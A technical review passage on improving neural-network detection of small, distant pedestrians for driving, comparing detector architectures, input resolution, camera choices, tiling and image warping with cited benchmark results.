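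The relative gap between adults and children was larger for some of the better detectors. Faster R-CNN missed 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children, while PRNet, a specialised pedestrian detector, missed 44.7% and 61.3%. Li et al. did not fix the number of false positives, so these figures can't be compared with the log-average miss rates above, and a detector that draws more boxes will score better.

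Darkness increased the miss rate for both children and adults. On average, the detectors missed 41.3% of children and 18.8% of adults by day, and 63.2% of children and 37.7% of adults at night. Judging from the percentages, the night-time sample contained only 71 children, so the exact size of the gap between children and adults at night is uncertain.

Li et al. suggest that small box size explains the gap between children and adults, and they show that both children and missed pedestrians tend to have smaller boxes. Their comparison doesn't match children with adults of the same pixel height, so it can't separate size from other causes, such as children's different body proportions or how few children appear in training sets. On CityPersons, the 2017 baseline's miss rate hardly changed with size above 75 pixels, which suggests size alone would not explain a large gap for nearer children.

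The study also used the "reasonable" subset, so it provides little evidence about children at long range. The subset usually excludes pedestrians less than 50 pixels tall, which for the example camera means a 1.1-metre child more than 45 metres away. A car travelling at 50 km/h on a wet road needs about 45 metres to stop, assuming the 1.5-second delay used earlier.

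## Which changes to the network help it find small pedestrians?

Some changes carry more of the image's fine detail through to the part of the network that outputs boxes. Others keep the network's layout but train it to make better use of the little detail a small person provides. Many of these changes add computation, which complicates comparisons because a bigger network or input image also finds more small people.

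### Feature pyramids and the stride-4 head

Most detectors consist of a backbone, a neck and several heads. The backbone turns the image into feature maps of increasing stride, the neck combines these maps, and the heads output boxes from the result. Nikouei, Baroutian and colleagues (2025) explain in *Small Object Detection* that the neck is needed because early maps locate objects precisely but hold little information about what they are, while deep maps do the opposite.

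An older solution, the image pyramid, runs a detector on copies of the image at several sizes, which multiplies the computation. A feature pyramid reuses the maps the backbone has already produced. It takes the stride-32 map, doubles its width and height, and merges it with the backbone's stride-16 map, then repeats the step to reach stride 8. The finished stride-8 map has fine cells, each holding information about a wide area around it. Many detectors add another pass from fine to coarse, which gives the coarse maps more precise location information.

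*Robust Small-scale Pedestrian Detection with Cued Recall via Memory Learning*, by Kim, Park and Ro, compares Faster R-CNN with and without a feature pyramid on thermal images of street scenes. The version with the pyramid missed 53.5% of people under 45 pixels tall, while the version without it missed 65.9%. The version with the pyramid also had a newer backbone, so the pyramid may account for only part of the difference.

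The usual pyramid stops at stride 8, and a P2 head extends it one more step, to stride 4. In the drone detector of *Edge-Constrained UAV Small-Object Detection with P2 Enhancement and Quantum-Inspired Lightweight Structure Search* (2026), the neck enlarges the coarser map, joins it to the backbone's stride-4 map, and passes the result through another block of convolutions. The new head is a complete fourth output branch, with its own layers for predicting the class, the box and the confidence that an object is there.

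With a 640 × 640 input, the stride-4 map has 25,600 cells, about three times as many as the other three maps together, and the network must compute and store values for all of them. Some designers offset part of this added computation and memory by dropping the P5 head. In *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026), which describes another drone detector, removing it saved 0.3 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) and 1.2 GFLOPs (billions of arithmetic operations per image).

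A stride-4 grid could in principle locate an object of 4 × 4 pixels, but 16 pixels contain almost no texture. The LAF-YOLOv10 paper puts the grid's main benefit at objects between 6 × 6 and 16 × 16 pixels. Pedestrian boxes of the same area are about 9 to 25 pixels tall. When the example camera's image is shrunk to 640 pixels wide, a 1.7-metre adult is that tall at about 47 to 124 metres. At full resolution, the same adult is less than 25 pixels tall only beyond about 140 metres.

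A P2 head should therefore help less when the input image is large, as in *YOLO11-4K* (2025). On panoramic images of 3,840 × 3,840 pixels, the extra head raised AP50 from 90.4 to 90.8, a smaller change than the baseline's variation of about 1.1 points between test splits. It also increased the time per image from 112 to 127 milliseconds.

### Shrinking the map without discarding values

A stride-2 convolution halves a map's width and height by skipping positions. The space-to-depth step instead cuts the map into 2 × 2 blocks and moves the values at the four positions in each block into separate channels. A map of 160 × 160 cells with 64 channels becomes a map of 80 × 80 cells with 256 channels, which holds the same 1.6 million numbers. An ordinary convolution then reduces the number of channels, and training determines what it keeps.

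This convolution has four times as many input channels as the strided convolution it replaces, so it needs four times the computation for an output of the same size. Sunkara and Luo made this replacement at seven places in YOLOv5, five in the backbone and two in the neck. The smallest version of the detector slowed from 6.3 to 7.3 milliseconds per image, and the largest from 10.1 to 10.3.

As described earlier, the gain in AP-small on COCO was smaller in the largest version than in the smallest. The two sizes in between each gained 2.4 points. In the largest version, AP over objects of all sizes fell from 49.0 to 48.5. A large network may already have enough channels to preserve the detail that a small one loses.

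Space-to-depth also leaves the grid as coarse as before. At stride 8, the centres of neighbouring cells are still 8 pixels apart, so a narrow person can fall between them. Only a finer output map or a larger input image changes that.

### Separate branches for small people

Clothing and separate limbs are visible on a person 200 pixels tall, but a person 20 pixels tall is only a blurry upright shape. Some researchers have concluded that a detector should use different filters for each. *Scale-aware Fast R-CNN for Pedestrian Detection* (2015) uses one sub-network for large people and another for small ones, and weights their outputs by the candidate's size. MS-CNN (2016) detects objects of different sizes at different layers.

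On Caltech, both detectors missed few near pedestrians but most of the rest. The scale-aware detector missed 2.8% of people at least 80 pixels tall and 62.6% of those below that height, while MS-CNN missed 3.3% and 60.5%. Rajaram and colleagues' separate models, described earlier, also gained mainly on large pedestrians. A dedicated branch can specialise in small people, but it can use only the detail that earlier layers pass to it.

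*Too Far to See?* (2017) took a more flexible approach, training a policy to adjust each box in small steps and pick the feature map to use. Zhang and colleagues start with a ResNet-50 backbone, which produces feature maps of stride 8, 16 and 32, and a proposal network that outputs 300 candidate boxes per image. A small recurrent network then refines each candidate. At each step, it reads the features in the box, combines them with information from earlier steps, and selects one of ten actions. These actions shift the box sideways or vertically, change its height, width or overall size, switch to another feature map, or stop.

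After each action, the network reads the features again and selects another action, typically about ten times. Reinforcement learning trains the policy with a reward that depends only on the final box. The reward is 1 if the box's IoU with a labelled pedestrian is above 0.7, 0 if it is below 0.2, and equal to the IoU in between. The region the policy reads is always at least 4 × 4 cells, or about 32 × 32 pixels on the finest map, so for a small person it includes some of the surroundings.

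Zhang and colleagues report two miss rates for the complete system, 30.8% and 41.9%, without reconciling them, so it is hard to tell how much of its gain over MS-CNN came from the policy. The initial proposals without the policy had a miss rate of 40.3%. If the higher figure for the complete system is right, the policy added nothing. Either way, most of the lead over MS-CNN came from the backbone and the combination of several maps.

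The gains were smaller on two other sets of street video. On one, the method missed 40.5% of people under 80 pixels, compared with 43.6% for the best older detector tested. On the other, it missed 45.6%, compared with 52.8%. The policy also took a lot of computation, about 3,000 evaluations per image, because it ran ten steps for each of 300 candidates.

Some later detectors also refine boxes in steps, but in a few fixed stages. Li and colleagues varied the number of stages in their detector, MAFE R-CNN, and tested it on SODA-D, a set of 24,828 driving images with many tiny objects. Using three stages instead of one raised AP from 31.0 to 32.7 and increased the number of parameters by about 5%. A fourth stage lowered AP to 32.4.

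### Making small people resemble large ones

A network can also propose a box around a small pedestrian and then reject it as background. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) measured this on CityPersons in *Self-Mimic Learning for Small-scale Pedestrian Detection*, using a version of Faster R-CNN, which proposes boxes in one stage and classifies them in the next. The proposals covered 97.6% of people between 50 and 75 pixels tall, but the classifier accepted only 83.3%. For the two taller groups, the classifier lost only 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points.

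Self-mimic learning adds a term to the training loss that pulls the features of small people towards those of large ones:

L = (1/M) × Σ ‖Fⱼ − Cⱼ‖²

M is the number of small-pedestrian boxes, Fⱼ holds the features of small pedestrian j, and Cⱼ is the average of the features of large pedestrians in the same image. Each set of features has 7 × 7 cells with 256 channels per cell, or 12,544 numbers. "Small" means up to 80 pixels tall and "large" means 80 to 120. Wu and colleagues leave out taller people because their features differ too much from those of small ones.

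The term affects only training, so the finished detector runs as fast as before. On CityPersons, it cut the miss rate for people between 50 and 75 pixels tall from 21.9% to 19.3%. Giving small people more weight in the loss lowered the rate only to 21.3% and slightly worsened the result on the whole "reasonable" subset. On Caltech, the term cut the miss rate for people of 30 pixels or less from 65.2% to 63.6%, a smaller gain on the people who are hardest to find. The method probably works by making the classifier rely on features that small and large people share. It can't restore detail that the camera didn't record.

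Kim and colleagues store features of large pedestrians so that the detector can also use them at run time. The store has 100 slots, each with a key and a value. When the detector proposes a box less than 115 pixels tall, it compares the box's features with every key and turns the similarities into weights. It then merges the weighted sum of the values with the original features. During training, the network learns the store's contents from cropped images of large pedestrians. The module and its connections increase the number of parameters by 3.6%.

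Feature super-resolution has a similar aim. Cheng and colleagues describe Perceptual GAN, which trains one network to make a small object's weak features resemble a large object's, and a second network to distinguish these imitations from real large-object features. The first network improves by producing imitations that the second misclassifies as real. The finished detector must run the first network on every small candidate, and Wu and colleagues object to the method because of that computation.

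Kim and colleagues re-implemented several of these methods and compared them on KAIST, a day-and-night driving dataset. The table gives the miss rates on the dataset's thermal images.

| Detector | Under 45 pixels | 45 to 115 pixels | 115 pixels or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, no feature pyramid | 65.9% | 31.7% | 8.7% |
| Feature super-resolution | 59.2% | 30.3% | 4.9% |
| Self-mimic learning | 58.6% | 26.7% | 13.2% |
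| Faster R-CNN with memory | 51.4% | 25.1% | 4.2% |
| Faster R-CNN with feature pyramid | 53.5% | 22.0% | 2.3% |
| The same, with memory | 46.4% | 18.2% | 2.0% |

The memory cut the miss rate for the smallest people by 14 points on the older detector but by 7 on the one with a feature pyramid. A detector with a feature pyramid, a newer backbone and no memory did nearly as well on the smallest people as the older detector with memory, and better on everyone else. Doubling the memory from 100 to 200 slots raised the miss rate for the smallest people from 51.4% to 58.3%.

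The comparison may understate how well the rival methods work, since Kim and colleagues built their own versions of them. Self-mimic learning made the detector worse on large pedestrians in Kim and colleagues' test, but in Wu and colleagues' own experiments it helped with large pedestrians too.

Li and colleagues extended the idea to every class of object in SODA-D, with a memory that stores typical features for each category. The memory raised AP for objects covering up to 144 pixels, equivalent to a pedestrian about 19 pixels tall, from 12.8 to 15.0. A new rule for selecting positive training examples did nearly as well, at 14.8. The rule uses the object's size and the detector's class confidence as well as the IoU, so small objects get more positive examples. It adds no computation at run time. The two changes together reached 15.3, so most of their gains overlapped.

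### Surroundings, attention and transformers

People recognise tiny objects largely from the surrounding scene, and a detector can do something similar if each cell has access to enough of the image. One way is to use a larger region around each candidate, as *Too Far to See?* does. Another is to combine features from neighbouring frames. *Small-scale Pedestrian Detection Based on Somatic Topology Localization and Temporal Feature Aggregation* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2018) does this and also locates each person by a line along the body instead of a box. All its changes together reduced the miss rate for small pedestrians on Caltech from 74.5% to 60.8%.

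Attention lets a cell draw on distant parts of the image directly. For each cell, the network scores how relevant every other cell is and sums their values, weighted by those scores. The cell that contains a distant person can then include information about the kerb, the road and nearby cars.

The number of comparisons in full attention rises with the square of the number of cells, so a stride-4 map of 25,600 cells would need about 655 million. MaxViT, an attention block designed to avoid this, compares each cell with the others in its own 8 × 8 window and then with an 8 × 8 grid of cells spread across the map. This takes about 3.3 million comparisons and still lets information travel the whole width of the image.

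Transformers are networks built mainly from attention, and early transformer detectors did poorly on small objects. In the COCO results that Sunkara and Luo compiled, DETR, the first well-known transformer detector, had the same overall AP as an improved Faster R-CNN (42.0) but a lower AP-small (20.5 against 26.6). DETR applies attention to a stride-32 map, on which the adult at 100 metres in the shrunken example image is about 0.15 of a cell wide.

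Newer transformer detectors also trailed older ones on SODA-D. Li and colleagues gave the detectors the same ResNet-50 backbone. For objects covering up to 144 pixels, RT-DETR (2024) scored an AP of 10.2 and Faster R-CNN (2015) scored 13.8, although RT-DETR trained for six times as many passes through the data. The comparison does not cover transformers with much larger pretrained backbones, which may do better.

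### MaxSPD-YOLO: testing the parts separately

Many papers add several modules at once and report the combined gain. In November 2026, Rizwan and colleagues instead added a stride-4 head, space-to-depth and attention one at a time to YOLO11n, the smallest version of the YOLO11 detector. They trained eleven configurations, including standard detectors for comparison, on colour images and on thermal images. They ran each combination with three different random starting values (seeds), for a total of 66 runs.

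Every run started from untrained weights and used 640 × 640 inputs. Rizwan and colleagues used 829 validation frames to choose the final design, then scored the models on 1,254 test frames. The colour and thermal images have separate labels, so scores on the two sets of images can't be compared with each other.

The complete design, MaxSPD-YOLO11n, has detection heads on P2, P3 and P4. It uses space-to-depth to shrink the backbone's feature map from stride 4 to 8 and from 8 to 16, and a MaxViT block to reach stride 4. The table shows AP-small averaged over three seeds.

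| Configuration | Parameters (millions) | GFLOPs | Time (ms) | Validation, colour / thermal | Test, colour / thermal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11n, heads on P3 to P5 | 2.58 | 6.4 | 0.92 | 26.8 / 24.9 | 31.5 / 21.0 |
| Heads on P2 to P4 | 0.88 | 9.3 | 0.99 | 30.0 / 27.7 | 35.9 / 22.2 |
| Space-to-depth added | 1.43 | 12.1 | 1.04 | 29.1 / 27.2 | 33.7 / 21.9 |
| MaxViT also added (MaxSPD-YOLO11n) | 1.47 | 13.8 | 1.68 | 30.3 / 28.1 | 36.0 / 22.8 |
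| MaxSPD-YOLO11n with a P5 head | 4.13 | 15.5 | 1.94 | 29.9 / 27.5 | 36.4 / 23.5 |

Moving the heads gave about 90% of the validation gain in AP-small on both kinds of image and added 0.07 milliseconds to the processing time per image. Adding space-to-depth lowered AP-small in every column. This doesn't contradict Sunkara and Luo, who kept the usual heads. In MaxSPD-YOLO, the lossless space-to-depth step comes after the stride-4 map, so the P2 head already has the detail it needs.

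The MaxViT block more than made up for the drop but accounted for most of the extra time. No run combined MaxViT with ordinary downsampling, so it is unclear whether space-to-depth contributes anything to the final model. Adding a further attention module, GAM, increased the time by 0.34 milliseconds and lowered overall validation AP by 0.9 points.

On the test images, all three MaxSPD-YOLO11n runs had higher AP-small than all three YOLO11n runs, in both colour and thermal. The gain was 4.5 points in colour (p = 0.002) and 1.8 in thermal (p = 0.04). The p-values account for differences between training runs but not for the choice of test images. Overall AP rose from 37.9 to 40.3 in colour and from 28.2 to 29.9 in thermal.

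AP for large objects fell from 58.9 to 55.3 in colour images but barely changed in thermal ones. Dropping the stride-32 head is a plausible cause. A pedestrian counts as large here only when about 150 pixels tall, which corresponds to an adult within 8 metres in the shrunken example image. The loss therefore probably affects the detection of cars more than of people, but pedestrians that close are the most dangerous to miss.

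The final model has 43% fewer parameters than YOLO11n but needs more than twice as many operations. The stride-32 layers it drops have many parameters but apply them at only 400 positions, while the stride-4 layers apply theirs at 25,600. The time per image rose from 0.92 to 1.68 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, not counting image preparation or the removal of duplicate boxes. A car at 100 km/h travels 2 centimetres in the extra time. The delay would be longer on a slower in-vehicle computer, which may also have to process images from several cameras.

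The study used one dataset, very small networks and one input size. AP-small covers bicycles, cars and dogs as well as people. The colour test images contain 4,735 labelled people and 10 dogs, and COCO's method weights each class equally, so a few dogs could noticeably affect the average. This may help explain why results on colour images varied so much between runs with P2 to P4 heads (standard deviation 3.2 points).

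"Small" is also a broad category at this input size. In the shrunken example image, it includes every adult beyond about 23 metres, so we can't tell from the scores whether the extra people detected were 30 or 100 metres away.

### A larger gain, on drone images

Wu (2025), in *Traffic Scene Small Target Detection Method Based on YOLOv8n-SPTS Model*, reports a much larger improvement from similar parts. The model adds space-to-depth steps to the backbone of YOLOv8n, another small detector, and replaces the head for large objects with a stride-4 head. It also has a heavier pooling block that combines information from areas of several sizes. AP50 rose from 41.8 to 52.6, and AP over the stricter COCO thresholds rose from 24.9 to 32.6.

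Wu presents the model as a detector for autonomous driving, but the images come from drones. Nearly everyone looks small from above and few objects fill the frame, so removing the large-object head does little harm. A car also has to detect people directly in front of it, who can appear large. MaxSPD-YOLO's similar changes raised colour AP by 2.4 points on driving images, compared with Wu's 7.7 points on drone images.

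Wu gives one score per model, with no repeated runs. More runs would probably still show a gain. Wu's gain in AP50 was 10.8 points, while the largest standard deviation between seeds in Rizwan and colleagues' test results was 2.2 points. The datasets differ, but the spread would have to be several times larger to explain the gain.

The gain is less certain to hold when computing budgets are matched. Wu doesn't report the number of operations or the running time. In MaxSPD-YOLO, the stride-4 head and space-to-depth nearly doubled the number of operations, and Wu's model has both plus the pooling block. Wu compared the model mostly with small, fast detectors. A fairer test would include the next size up of YOLOv8. In YOLOv5, moving from the smallest size to the next raised AP on COCO from 28.0 to 37.4 without any new modules.

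### Better modules or more computation?

The same doubt applies to many of the published gains. A new module usually adds computation, and papers rarely give the baseline the same extra computation through more layers or a larger input. In Wu and colleagues' self-mimic study, enlarging the input image by 1.3 times cut the baseline's miss rate for people between 50 and 75 pixels from 21.9% to 18.3%, a bigger improvement than the new loss gave.

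In Sunkara and Luo's timings, a larger network without space-to-depth was also faster and better at finding small objects than a smaller one with it. The smallest YOLOv5 with space-to-depth took 7.3 milliseconds per image and had an AP-small of 16.0, while the next size up without it took 6.4 milliseconds and reached 21.1. The larger network had more than three times as many parameters, so space-to-depth may still suit a computer with very little memory.

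Rizwan and colleagues also tested YOLO11s, the next size up from YOLO11n, and it nearly matched their own model, MaxSPD-YOLO11n. YOLO11s had an overall AP of 39.6 in colour and 30.0 in thermal, against 40.3 and 29.9 for MaxSPD-YOLO11n, and these differences could be due to chance. Its AP-small was lower in colour (34.7 against 36.0) and slightly higher in thermal (23.1 against 22.8). YOLO11s needed about 55% more operations but ran faster (1.35 milliseconds against 1.68), because MaxSPD-YOLO11n uses attention on a large map, which is slow for the number of operations it involves.

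Some changes improve detection while adding little or no computation at run time. Self-mimic learning adds none, and it cut the miss rate from 18.3% to 16.3% on the enlarged images. Li and colleagues' selection of training examples also adds none. Moving the heads to P2 to P4 adds little. With that change, YOLO11n had a higher AP-small in colour images (35.9) than YOLO11s, while using less than half the operations and taking 0.99 milliseconds per image. In thermal images it scored 22.2, slightly below YOLO11s.

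None of the 66 runs tested plain YOLO11n on larger images. The number of operations in this kind of network grows in proportion to the number of pixels, so YOLO11n could process an image about 940 pixels wide, instead of 640, with the 13.8 GFLOPs that MaxSPD-YOLO11n uses. The adult at 100 metres would then be 17 pixels tall instead of 12.

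## Do more pixels help, and can a vehicle afford to process them?

For a similar amount of computation, enlarging the input image seems to improve detection more than enlarging the network. *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?* (Becker, Bayer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on aerial photographs at several input sizes. On VisDrone, a set of drone images, the small version of YOLOv10 scored an AP of 38.5 with an input 2,048 pixels wide and needed 128 GFLOPs. The medium version scored 36.8 at 1,280 pixels and needed 136 GFLOPs.

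A vehicle can enlarge any image before processing it, but it can only add real detail by changing the camera.

### A denser sensor or a longer lens

A denser sensor divides the same view into more pixels, while a longer lens spreads a narrower view over the same number of pixels. The table gives the results of the pinhole formula for a 1.7-metre adult 200 metres away.

| Camera | Focal length (pixels) | Adult's height at 200 m | Width of view at 20 m | Width of view at 200 m |
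|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,920 pixels wide, 50° | 2,059 | 18 pixels | 19 m | 187 m |
| 3,840 wide, 50° | 4,117 | 35 pixels | 19 m | 187 m |
| 1,920 wide, 30° | 3,583 | 30 pixels | 11 m | 107 m |
| 3,840 wide, 30° | 7,166 | 61 pixels | 11 m | 107 m |

If the software shrinks every image to 640 pixels wide, the denser sensor gives no benefit. The adult is then 6 pixels tall with the 50-degree lens and 10 with the 30-degree lens, whichever sensor is used.

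The longer lens narrows the field of view. At 20 metres, the 30-degree camera covers only about 5 metres on either side of its axis, so it can miss someone on the pavement. On a curve with a radius of 300 metres, the middle of the lane leaves the 30-degree view about 157 metres ahead, compared with 262 metres for the 50-degree view. Engineers therefore often pair a narrow camera with a wide one.

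The light that reaches the sensor from a distant person depends on the width of the lens opening and the exposure time, so spreading the person over more pixels leaves less light for each. Doubling the number of pixels in both directions on the same sensor gives each pixel a quarter of the light. Using a longer lens to narrow the field of view from 50 to 30 degrees, with the same opening, leaves each pixel about a third. A wider opening can make up this loss, but it makes the lens bigger. Software can also add neighbouring pixels together at night, but this loses the extra detail.

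More pixels don't reduce the blur from the car's rotation either, relative to the pedestrian's size. If the car turns at 5 degrees a second during a 20-millisecond exposure, the image of the adult at 200 metres smears by half the adult's width in both the first and the last camera in the table. The smear grows from 3.6 pixels to 12.5, but the adult's width in pixels grows by the same factor.

A narrow-angle camera also has to be aligned with the vehicle's other sensors. A mounting error of 0.1 degrees shifts the apparent position of an object 200 metres away by 35 centimetres, half the width of a typical pedestrian box. Software that matches boxes between sensors could pair a pedestrian with the wrong object.

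The denser sensor's other drawback is that it produces more data. A 3,840 by 2,160 image has 8.3 million pixels, four times as many as a 1,920 by 1,080 image. At 30 frames a second and 12 bits per pixel, each camera produces 3 gigabits of uncompressed data a second instead of 0.75.

*Vision System for Detecting a Small Object at Far Range* (Miyahara, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a prototype that used a single high-resolution camera with a narrow lens to detect traffic cones and estimate their distance out to 150 metres, with an accuracy of 5.3 metres. A follow-up, *Vision System for Detecting a Small Object with Arbitrary Shape* (Miyahara, Li and colleagues, 2020), reports a distance accuracy of 4 metres for cones between 50 and 150 metres away. That version could also detect a tyre and a piece of cardboard, using the lane to estimate their distance because their size was unknown.

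A 70-centimetre cone at 150 metres is as tall in the image as an adult at about 360 metres. But cones stand still and have bright colours, which makes them easier to detect than a pedestrian in dark clothes. The accuracy figures also measure how well the system located the objects it detected, so they don't indicate how many it would miss.

### How much of the gain is new detail?

Larger inputs clearly help detectors find small objects in driving video. *FOVEA* (Thavamani, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested Faster R-CNN on Argoverse-HD, which contains 1,920 by 1,200 pixel videos recorded from a car in two US cities. The "person" column covers people of all sizes.

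| Input width | AP-small | AP for persons | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 960 pixels | 4.9 | 22.8 | 51 ms |
| 1,440 pixels | 11.6 | 29.6 | 87 ms |
| 1,920 pixels | 16.8 | 33.1 | 135 ms |

Much of such a gain can come from enlarging the images alone. Thavamani, Li and colleagues tested this in *Learning to Zoom and Unzoom* (2023) with another detector, RetinaNet, on the same videos. Its AP over all objects was 22.6 on images 960 pixels wide. Stretching those images to 1,440 pixels, which adds no information, raised the AP to 28.5, while images with real detail at that width gave 29.5. At 1,920 pixels the real detail mattered more, and the AP was 31.9 compared with 28.4 for the stretched images.

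Becker and colleagues' results fit this pattern. A typical VisDrone image is about 1,360 pixels wide, but raising the input from 1,280 to 2,048 pixels still increased the AP of the small YOLOv10 from 33.7 to 38.5. A car with an ordinary camera could therefore find more small pedestrians by enlarging its images before processing them. Processing the extra pixels takes the same amount of computation whether they come from the sensor or from enlarging the image.

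According to Becker and colleagues, a detector finds almost nothing smaller than about 6 pixels in the network's input. If size means the square root of the box's area, this is an adult about 9 pixels tall. With the example camera, an adult appears that tall at about 125 metres when the image is shrunk to 640 pixels wide, and at about 370 metres at full resolution.

Above that limit, a lack of pixels is only part of why small objects are missed. When Becker and colleagues halved the resolution of large objects, the share detected fell by only 0.03. The share was another 0.09 lower for objects of the same apparent size that were already small in the original images, probably because they were more often crowded or partly hidden. Drone images contain far more crowding than a typical road, so this gap may be smaller for a lone pedestrian on a highway.

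### Why the computation grows

Convolutions run at every position in an image, so doubling its width and height quadruples the computation. The small YOLOv10 model needed 128 GFLOPs at an input size of 2,048 pixels, 203 at 2,560 and 298 at 3,072, an increase roughly in proportion to the total number of pixels.

Run time on a fast desktop graphics card (an RTX 5090) rose from 9.6 to 13.6 and then 21.0 milliseconds. If it kept growing in proportion to the pixels, an image 3,840 pixels wide would take about 33 milliseconds, which is all the time between frames at 30 frames a second. A vehicle has several cameras and usually a less powerful computer.

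Memory can limit input size before processing time does, especially in training, which has to store the intermediate results for every layer. Becker and colleagues couldn't train the small YOLOv10 at 3,072 pixels with their usual batch of three images. Running the version trained at 2,560 pixels on 3,072-pixel images improved the AP by only 0.1.

### Cutting the image into tiles

Slicing avoids the memory limit by running the detector on one piece of the image at a time. Akyon, Altinuc and Temizel (2022), in *Slicing Aided Hyper Inference and Fine-tuning for Small Object Detection*, cut each image into overlapping tiles, enlarged them and ran the detector on each one. Their software, SAHI, then maps the detected boxes back onto the full image and removes duplicates.

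The overlap matters because a tile border can cut a person in two. With tiles of 640 by 640 pixels and a 25% overlap, anyone less than 160 pixels tall fits inside at least one tile. The overlap also adds computation. An image of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels needs 40 tiles, which together contain about twice as many pixels as the image itself.

On VisDrone, slicing plus a pass over the whole image raised the AP50 of three detectors by 5.1 to 5.3 points without retraining. The abstract gives a gain of 6.8 points for one of them, FCOS, but the results table shows 5.2. Leaving out the whole-image pass lowered the TOOD detector's AP50 on large objects from 50.0 to 43.6, which matters for driving because the pedestrians who look largest to a car's camera are the closest ones. Akyon and colleagues don't give run times, but they note that computing time grows in proportion to the number of slices while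 memory use stays fixed.

These gains look smaller when compared with a detector that already works on a larger image. The table shows Becker and colleagues' results for the small YOLOv10 on VisDrone. They used the held-out images only once, after fixing their settings.

| Method | AP, validation images | AP, held-out images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, 2,048 pixels | 38.5 | 33.5 | 9.6 ms |
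| One pass, 2,560 pixels | 39.5 | 34.0 | 13.6 ms |
| 2,048 pixels plus tiles, ordinary merging | 38.9 | 33.3 | 50.8 ms |
| 2,048 pixels plus tiles, improved merging | 40.7 | 35.3 | 77.3 ms |

The improved version combines the detector's raw outputs before the detector decides on boxes, whereas ordinary merging combines finished boxes. It also gives less weight to predictions near a tile's border, where the detector may see only part of an object. It was the most accurate method but took nearly six times as long as the single pass at 2,560 pixels. Becker and colleagues chose its final settings after seeing some of the VisDrone results, so its 1.3-point gain over that single pass on the held-out images is the better measure of its benefit.

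Tiles did better on DOTA, whose aerial images are several thousand pixels wide and were too large for training at full size. Tiles with improved merging raised the AP50 of the small YOLOv10 from 65.5 to 71.0, but also raised the time per image from 28 to 134 milliseconds. A car's 8-megapixel image lies between the two cases. Becker and colleagues recommend a single pass at the highest resolution at which the model can be trained when speed matters more than the last points of accuracy, as it does in a moving car.

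Much of the computation in slicing goes to tiles that contain only sky or empty road. *ROI-Gated SAHI* (2026) proposes using a small, fast network to find regions that may contain objects and slicing only those. A car can often use geometry to choose which regions to slice.

### Cropping and stretching the far road

On a straight, flat road, distant people appear close to the vanishing point, where the edges of the road seem to meet. A car can therefore run its detector once on a shrunken copy of the whole image and again on a full-resolution crop around that point.

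When the image from the 3,840-pixel camera with the 30-degree lens is shrunk to 1,280 by 720 pixels, the adult at 200 metres is 20 pixels tall. In a 1,280-by-720 crop at full resolution, the same adult is 61 pixels tall. Processing both the shrunken image and the crop means processing 22% as many pixels as the original image contains.

The crop is only 10 degrees wide, though. A car at 100 km/h needs 97 metres for a hard stop with a 1.5-second delay. At that distance the crop extends 8.7 metres to either side, enough to include a pedestrian who is 5.6 metres from the car's path and on course to be hit. At 50 metres it extends only 4.5 metres, and on the 300-metre curve the lane leaves a fixed crop after 53 metres. The crop therefore has to follow the road, using a map, the steering angle or an estimate of the vanishing point.

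Warping avoids the hard edge of a crop. The software shrinks the image unevenly, so that the far road keeps most of its detail while the sky and the nearest road lose more. *FOVEA* does this in four steps:

1. A map marks where small objects are likely to be, based either on all the labelled boxes in the training set or on the detections in the previous frame.
2. The software samples the original image more densely where the map has high values. It stretches whole rows and columns, so that boxes remain rectangles.
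3. An ordinary detector runs on the small, warped image.
4. The software converts the corners of each box back to their positions in the original image.

*Learning to Zoom and Unzoom* instead reverses the distortion on the feature maps inside the network, so the method also works for tasks other than drawing bounding boxes. *Learned Two-Plane Perspective Prior based Image Resampling for Efficient Object Detection* (Ghosh, Reddy and colleagues, 2023) bases the warp on the geometry of the road. Its network estimates the vanishing point and learns how much to enlarge a ground plane and a second plane above it, which covers traffic lights and other high objects.

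All three groups tested on Argoverse-HD, shrinking the images to half their width and height. The table compares ordinary shrinking, warping and the full-size image. Times are comparable only within a row because the groups used different graphics cards.

| Method | AP-small: shrunk / warped / full size | Time (ms): shrunk / warped / full size |
|---|---|---|
| Thavamani and colleagues, 2021 | 4.9 / 10.3 / 16.8 | 51 / 51 / 135 |
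| Thavamani and colleagues, 2023, zoom based on previous frame | 3.7 / 6.1 / 11.4 | 36 / 39 / 98 |
| Ghosh and colleagues, 2023 | 4.9 / 14.5 / 16.8 | 78 / 105 / 220 |

Ghosh and colleagues' warp captured about 80% of the benefit of the full-size image in about half the time. Using a fixed, average vanishing point instead of estimating one for each image lowered its AP-small to 12.7, even though car cameras mostly point straight down the road. The tests used older detectors and graphics cards, but the trade-off between accuracy and speed should carry over because it depends on how many pixels the network processes.

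Warping also has risks for pedestrian detection. Some of the failures shown in *Learning to Zoom and Unzoom* involve objects near the edge of the image, where the warp removes detail and where a person stepping off a nearby kerb may appear. If the software uses the previous frame's detections to choose which areas to enlarge, a distant pedestrian it hasn't detected yet gets no extra pixels.

A fixed map avoids this but may suit only one camera. When Thavamani and colleagues applied their Argoverse-HD map to BDD100K, another driving dataset, without retraining, AP fell from 15.1 to 13.7. The map based on previous detections reached 16.4.

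### Computing fine features only where they are needed

A network can also choose internally where to compute fine features. QueryDet (2022) first looks for signs of small objects on a coarse feature map, then computes the fine map only around those places. This avoids most of the computation that a full stride-4 or stride-8 map would need. *ESOD* (2024) points out that methods of this kind usually need extra computation to find those places.

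*HGSQ* (2026) applies the idea to transformers, using a heatmap of likely object positions to select 300 places for the network to examine. On aerial images, the detector reached an AP of 67.5 at 99 frames a second, compared with 61.5 at 80 frames a second when the network used a fixed set of learned starting points. The heatmap version also appears to have had three decoding layers instead of six, which probably accounts for some of the extra speed. With only 100 places, it ran at 128 frames a second, but its AP dropped to 64.0.

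Selective computation saves time only when most of the image is empty, and it misses any pedestrian that the coarse stage fails to detect. The adult at 200 metres is 0.6 of a cell tall on the stride-32 map of the 1,920-pixel, 50-degree camera, and may produce no detectable signal there. The coarse stage therefore has to accept many weak candidates.

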